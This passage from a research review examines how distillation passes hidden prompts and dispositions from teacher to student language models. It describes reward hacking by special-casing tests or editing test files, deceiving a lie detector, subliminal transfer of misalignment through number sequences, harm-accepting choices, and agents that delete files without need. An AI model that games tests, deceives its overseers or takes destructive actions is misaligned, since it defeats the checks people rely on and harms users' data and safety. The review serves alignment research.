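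AR-OPD also reduced leakage, in which a student writes as if it could see the hidden information. In Zhang's example, a trained student refers to a "reference solution" that is not in its prompt. Zhang counted such shortcuts at 21 points during training. The counts averaged 12.95 with the fully informed teacher and 7.52 with AR-OPD, but by the end they were closer, at 23 and 18. Penaloza and colleagues noticed a similar problem with words such as "hint", on which their teacher and student diverged sharply. Penalising the student for using these words made little difference to how well it did its tasks. Openly mentioning a hidden solution may therefore matter less than writing confidently because of one, which is harder to find by searching for particular words.

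### A manner of writing or a method

A worked solution can teach a student some mathematics if training separates the content from the style. Qiu and Agarwal tested this with thinking on for both teacher and student, so that the solution was the only difference between them. After 100 steps, the three Qwen3 models scored 1.92 to 3.57 points lower than before training with ordinary OPSD, and 0.74 to 1.86 points higher with a variant called Purified OPSD. The variant also scores the student's attempt with a teacher that sees the solution but not the question, and subtracts that teacher's signal (*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, 2026).

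The subtraction reduces the reward for words that the solution alone makes likely, whatever the question. The remaining reward depends more on how the solution answers the question. If this is why Purified OPSD works, the ordinary teacher's scores contained some useful mathematics, but they also pushed the student to write like someone who knows the answer, and that harm outweighed the benefit.

The balance could change with model size. Most of these studies tested mathematics and used models with no more than 8 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at using feedback, as the SDPO results suggest, and at inferring what the teacher was shown. But a larger model that already searches well could also lose more from a teacher that discourages searching.

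In mathematics, the evidence so far suggests that students mostly copy the teacher's writing style. A solution's content helps with one problem, but its confident style can spread to every problem the student attempts. Copying style helps when the teacher has thinking turned on and no solution, because the teacher's style then suits someone who doesn't know the answer. Agents seem to learn more of a method, since the records show them how to look up what they don't know.

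## Hidden instructions and dispositions that reach the student

Students pick up much more of the teacher's hidden context when it stays the same across a whole training set, as an instruction or a general attitude can, than when it changes with every problem, as a worked solution does. They sometimes pick up the instruction or attitude from text in which a reader can find no trace of it.

### Distilling an instruction

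Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. The 2021 version used a long prompt of sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. Later researchers used the method to train a model to directly answer questions that it had needed to reason through step by step. Ye and colleagues' 2026 version trains the student on its own answers.

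Policy averaging does no harm when the prompt is the same in every example, because there is only one hidden context to average over and the average is exactly how the teacher behaves under that prompt. The part of the loss that no student can remove is then zero. For example, the student can learn to tell customers that a company's help desk closes at six if that fact is in the prompt. But if the prompt also contains each customer's account, which differs between examples, the student again has to guess about refunds.

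However, the loss covers only the questions in the training set. If none of them is about opening hours, a student could match the teacher perfectly on that set without having learned when the help desk closes.

Developers also use context distillation to teach written rules. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, a model answers requests with the relevant safety rules in its prompt, and its reasoning discusses how they apply. A judge that is also given the rules filters out poor answers. The model then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the rules removed from the prompt. A later stage of reinforcement learning again uses a judge that has the rules. Because the student has to produce the reasoning as well as the answer, it learns to recall the rules and apply them to new requests. This teaches more of the reasons behind the answers than copying refusals would,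 although a student can write about a rule without being guided by it.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

Removing a prompt can also teach a model unwanted behaviour such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model might write a program that recognises a test input and returns the expected output. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) produced a model that hacked more after training only on honest solutions, although people often assume that a model hacks because its training rewarded hacks.

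They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with several test cases, one of which had the wrong expected output. An honest program would fail that test. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They added a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to treat some inputs as special cases. It hacked in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones, which left a dataset of 146 examples.
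3. They removed the system prompt and trained the model on these examples, including the reasoning before each answer.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before training. When the researchers trained it on the same answers but left the system prompt in place, it hacked less.

The reasoning in the examples probably explains this. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In one example, the model planned to return the first of three numbers where the tests seemed to require it, but then wrote a function that correctly returned the largest. These thoughts were a response to an instruction in the system prompt, but the student is trained without that prompt, so it learns to think this way about an ordinary request and may act on the thought when given a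 new problem.

To see whether other models would react the same way, ariana_azarbal and colleagues trained several on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot before training. But every model hacked more after training without the system prompt than after training with it. The honest answers seem to discourage hacking, while the reasoning seems to encourage it. The reasoning adds little for a model that already reasons about the tests most of the time.

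Readers of the post raised several objections:

- **Filtering.** Removing the hacks could leave mostly problems that are hard to hack, where talking about the tests is as close to hacking as an answer can get. The researchers replied that with ten attempts at each problem, they could often keep an honest answer even where hacks were common. This reduces the bias but does not remove it, because a problem with ten hacks still drops out.
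- **Labels.** A language model judged which answers were honest, and it could have missed some hacks. The researchers read many of the examples themselves and removed two or three that it had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
- **The baseline.** According to the post, honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. But the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so it taught the model to hack when told to. Training on hacks without the prompt had the strongest effect of all.

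The most informative missing experiment is training on the programs without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, something in the honest code itself would have to pass on the tendency. The researchers agreed the experiment would be valuable. They also said that this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

### Changing the prompt the other way

Several of the same researchers then tried the opposite contrast, which they call recontextualisation. The model answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, then trains on those answers under a prompt that permits or requests it. For example, it might write an email after being told to be honest, then train on that email as if it had been told to lie. The aim is for the model to learn from good answers to behave well even when invited not to, and from bad answers to misbehave only on request.

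In one test, GPT-4.1-mini was trained on whichever of 50 answers scored highest on a measure that was easy to game, such as a count of keywords. Ordinary training increased gaming. Recontextualised training reduced it, but only when the training prompt encouraged gaming; irrelevant prompts did not help. A vague request to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than naming the exact trick, which is useful because developers may not know in advance how their scoring can be gamed.

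Another test used a reward that relied on an unreliable lie detector. Recontextualisation again reduced deception. However, the researchers later found that the mismatched prompts had caused the training algorithm to skip many updates, and that random prompts worked about as well. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the model deceived more often after recontextualised training (6.0% of cases) than after ordinary training (4.4%). The method also made some models slightly worse at following instructions, so it seems most useful when the reward is known to be faulty.

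A simpler relative, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the bad behaviour during training and removes it afterwards. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this with two Qwen models in an environment where they could cheat by changing the test file or the checking function. The models exploited this loophole almost every time during training, when the prompt included a sentence hinting at it, but almost never without that sentence. They had learned to cheat when prompted, much as GPT-4o-mini did when its system prompt stayed in place.

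All these results depend on the difference between the prompt that produced an answer and the prompt paired with it in training. Whatever the training prompt does not explain about the answer becomes part of the student's default behaviour.

### Preferences carried by numbers

In the perfect-labels experiment, a careful reader of the training data could have noticed the talk of passing tests. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described in 2025, the training data have no apparent connection with what the student picks up. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their main experiment. A teacher prompted to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on these numbers sometimes comes to prefer cats. It may name them when asked for its favourite animal, and may also bring them up with a joke.

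The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also found it in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Besides picking up harmless preferences, students became misaligned, meaning that they gave harmful or dishonest answers, after training on numbers, code or reasoning written by a misaligned teacher.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this when teacher and student start from the same weights. The idea is easiest to see for a single small step. Suppose that training changes the teacher's weights by d, and let J be the matrix of how each output on the student's training inputs responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately Jd. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's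 own change is

d · (JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ on a training input, whatever that input is about. If the teacher's change was a small step that reduced some loss, the student's step will also reduce that loss or leave it unchanged. Training on number sequences could strengthen a student's preference for cats in this way because that preference and the ability to continue number sequences depend on many of the same weights.

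The theorem covers only a single small training step, and real fine-tuning takes many. It also assumes that the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs, whereas a student trained on text sees only samples from them. It doesn't show how far the student moves or whether the trait becomes strong enough to notice. If the two networks start from different weights, the argument gives no reason to expect any transfer.

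The method of fine-tuning may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this for the GPT models. Some of the studies described below also used LoRA, so their results might not hold for full fine-tuning.

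One objection to the argument that intent does not transfer was that the easiest policy to learn depends on what the student already knows. The theorem strengthens this objection because, if the student starts as a copy of the teacher, the easiest way to match the teacher's outputs may be to change the way the teacher did.

### Attitudes to harm in science answers

Different companies' models do not share weights, so transfer between them needs another explanation. Tang and Yen reported such transfer in ordinary distillation in *Imprinting* (October 2026). They made two versions of Qwen3-32B with opposite attitudes to harm by training them on the same short scenarios with opposite endings. They then had both versions answer science and mathematics questions, kept only the questions that every version answered correctly, and trained smaller models on those answers.

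The students' attitudes were measured with ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. In one scenario, faster routes would halve a fleet's delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two students based on IBM's Granite-4.1-8B listed much the same advantages and risks, but the one whose teacher accepted harm chose the faster routes, noting that competitors already took such risks, while the other kept the safe routes.

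Harm avoidance is the share of such scenarios in which the model chooses the safe option. Students based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.73% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and 31.01% after training on the harm-accepting teacher's, a gap of 27.72 percentage points. The gap was 23.48 points for students based on Granite and 31.40 points for the teachers themselves, so most of the teachers' difference reached the students. Students of the unmodified Qwen3-32B fell in between, which shows that both attitudes had an effect. All these students also got better at the kind of questions they had trained on.

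The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and Granite students of those teachers barely differed from one another. The harm-avoiding students were less willing to pursue the objective even in control scenarios where only property was at stake, so they had become more cautious in general rather than simply better at judging risk.

The students showed no consistent difference on benchmarks of harmful requests. Tang and Yen take this as a sign that imprinting mainly transfers the particular disposition they had trained into the teachers. But the teachers barely differed on these benchmarks either, so the students had almost no difference to inherit. On one benchmark, the harm-accepting teacher complied with 5.5% of requests and the harm-avoiding teacher with 5.0%.

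### The few words that matter

Earlier work on number sequences had traced much of the transfer to divergence tokens. To find them, the researchers give both teachers the same text up to each point in an answer and compare their most likely next tokens. A token in the answer is a divergence token if it is the top prediction of the teacher that wrote the answer but not of the other teacher.

Only about 2% of the tokens in the science answers met this definition, and most were unremarkable. The divergence tokens in the harm-accepting teacher's answers included "spread", "how" and "rather", while those in the other teacher's included "hold" and "outcome". The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none in the other's. A list of suspicious words would therefore be of little use.

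Tang and Yen retrained the students without letting the divergence tokens count towards the loss. As a comparison, they left out an equal number of other tokens chosen at random. The table shows harm avoidance:

| Student and tokens left out | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
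| Qwen2.5-7B, divergence | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, none | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, divergence | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens removed more than half the gap for Granite and less than a third for Qwen, with no significant loss of accuracy on science questions. For Qwen, nearly all of the reduction came from the harm-avoiding teacher's student. The harm-accepting teacher's student, the one a developer would worry about, hardly changed.

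The gap also remained after another model paraphrased the answers. With one paraphrasing model, 63% to 66% of the words the researchers had picked from the original divergence positions were still divergence tokens. So the signal does not depend on the exact wording, and models with different weights can pick it up. This may be because the answers contain faint signs of attitude that any model trained on human text can recognise, but Tang and Yen did not test this directly.

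They also tried to correct the students afterwards with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Harm avoidance rose, but it stayed lower in students of the harm-accepting teacher. For Qwen, it reached 39.3% in those students, compared with 52.1% in students of the unmodified teacher.

### Political and religious opinions

Opinions can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated tasks. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to answer survey questions as one of two groups of Americans would, with the groups divided by party, education or religion. These versions then answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers trained smaller models from three families on the answers.

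To compare the results, the researchers counted how many of a model's survey answers matched the majority of each group and calculated

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Students of a teacher that favoured group 1 had higher average agreement than students of a teacher that favoured group 2. This was true for every task, student model and pair of groups, and also for survey questions the teachers had not been trained on.

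The common-sense questions and the surveys both used numbered options, so a student might have done well on those questions just by learning to prefer certain numbers. This cannot explain all of the results, because the general-knowledge questions used letters and the mathematics answers were free text.

### What the teacher contributes and what the data contribute

When a teacher writes the training text, its influence is hard to separate from that of the text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated them by having one model supply the text and another score it. Their teachers had learned to give harmful answers in one narrow setting, such as medical advice or sports criticism. Each student started from the same model as its teacher and trained on harmless questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of coherent but misaligned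 answers was as follows:

| How the student learned | Varied everyday questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Own answers, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's full probabilities on its own answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The original model gave such answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers 83.3%. In the middle row, the student never saw any text the teacher wrote. In a similar experiment, the researchers removed misaligned answers before each update, and the student still became just as misaligned. This suggests that the teacher was not only rewarding the student's own occasional bad answers.

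The harmful influence reached the students even when no model had written the text. When the misaligned teachers scored the official solutions to the mathematics problems, the students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. The teachers' probabilities contained information that the text lacked, just as the large network's probabilities for other digits taught the small network about 3s.

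Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where the student misbehaves, while the data determine how much. In one comparison on Qwen3-14B, a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring produced students with average rates of 52.8% and 51.7%, depending on which of two misaligned models had written the text. A teacher misaligned on sports summaries produced students with rates of 12.8% and 16.4%. Changing the source of the text changed the average rate by less than four points here, but changing the questions had a much larger effect in the table above.

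The students' misbehaviour also followed the type of task more than the subject. If the teacher had learned to give bad medical advice, its student was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. Conversely, an aligned teacher brought misaligned students back to nearly their original behaviour, even without any examples about safety.

On-policy training also transferred attitudes to harm in Tang and Yen's study, where students and teachers came from different base models. The gaps were only 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite, about a third of the gaps from training on the teachers' answers. On-policy training did relatively better in Askin and colleagues' experiments, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show whether shared weights explain this.

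### Agents trained on filtered records

An agent that acts on files and accounts can do more damage than one that answers surveys. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave a teacher a habit of deleting things, then had it write plans for tasks that didn't require deletion, such as producing reports. They discarded every plan that contained a word like "remove" or "purge" and trained students on the rest.

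The students then handled ambiguous tasks. Given a suspicious file, for example, they could delete it or do something milder, such as archive it. When teacher and student were both Llama-3.1-8B, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. A Qwen student of the same teacher reached 25.5%, up from 16.2%, but its rate fell in one of three runs.

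Not all of this was inherited. Further training can make a model less safe even if its teacher has no unusual disposition. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason. In one comparison with distilled models, the safety score fell from 80% to 20%. Dang and colleagues controlled for this kind of effect with a teacher trained on the same tasks and format, but with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. Its students chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks did so in 16.4%, apparently because they had learned to commit to an action immediately.

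The difference from the controls was clearer in a simulated environment where the agent's actions took effect and it could investigate before acting. The deletion-biased teacher's students acted destructively first in 24.9% of episodes, compared with about 5% for the two groups of control students and 3.2% for the original model.

It is not clear how the students picked up the habit. The biased teacher's plans were short and abrupt, but so were the control teachers'. The actions in its plans that passed the filter were milder than the control's, so copying them should have made the students more careful. The filter itself may have passed on the habit through the pattern of missing plans, even if each remaining plan was harmless. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', and in one run it left plans for only 22 of the 60 tasks. However,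 the filter removed a much smaller share of larger models' plans, and their students still inherited the habit.

An automated auditor that checked each plan for signs of destruction flagged only one in 1,200, and removing that plan did not reduce the transfer. Dang and colleagues recommend testing how teachers and students behave in ambiguous situations, since inspecting the data is not enough.

### Dispositions or intents?

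All these students acquired dispositions, but it is less clear whether any acquired an intent, because the studies included only some of the relevant tests.

Tang and Yen varied the name of a harmful tool that an agent could use when its proper tools kept failing. The name either made the harm obvious or was innocuous, but the tool's description stated the harmful consequences in both cases. When the name made the harm obvious, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose the tool more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher under all six kinds of pressure tested. When the name was innocuous, this pattern was less consistent. The name should not matter to an agent that weighs the consequences, so part of what the students inherited seems to be a reaction to how the tool is named.

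When Dang and colleagues forbade destruction in the prompt, their students acted destructively in no more than 3% of trials in nearly all conditions. With only one alternative to deletion, the students chose a destructive action 82.7% of the time and the original model 77.2%. With the full set of alternatives, the figures were 35.5% and 1.2%. This looks like a changed default for unclear cases, which explicit instructions can override. Dang and colleagues also gave students free tools for investigating before they acted, which resembles the chance to check where the parcel is. The habit persisted, although the scoring did not account for whether what the students found justified a deletion.

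A measured preference can be less stable than it looks. Liu and colleagues told models with known political leanings to ignore earlier instructions and give the other side's answer. Among models that ended up agreeing with Democrats, those that had leaned that way from the first stage of training switched on 14% of questions, while those that had started neutral switched on 39%. The researchers ran this test only on models of the kind used as teachers, not on the students.

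None of these studies removed the student's usual means of reaching a goal to see whether it would find another. A tester could take away the deletion tools but leave one that overwrites files. A student that had only learned to favour certain commands would probably leave the files alone, while one that wanted them gone might overwrite them. A tester could also tell the agent running the delivery fleet that every parcel will arrive on time by either route. If it then chose the safe route, it had probably been accepting the risk to make the deliveries on time. If it still chose the dangerous one, its explanation about efficiency would be something it had learned to write rather than the reason for its choice.
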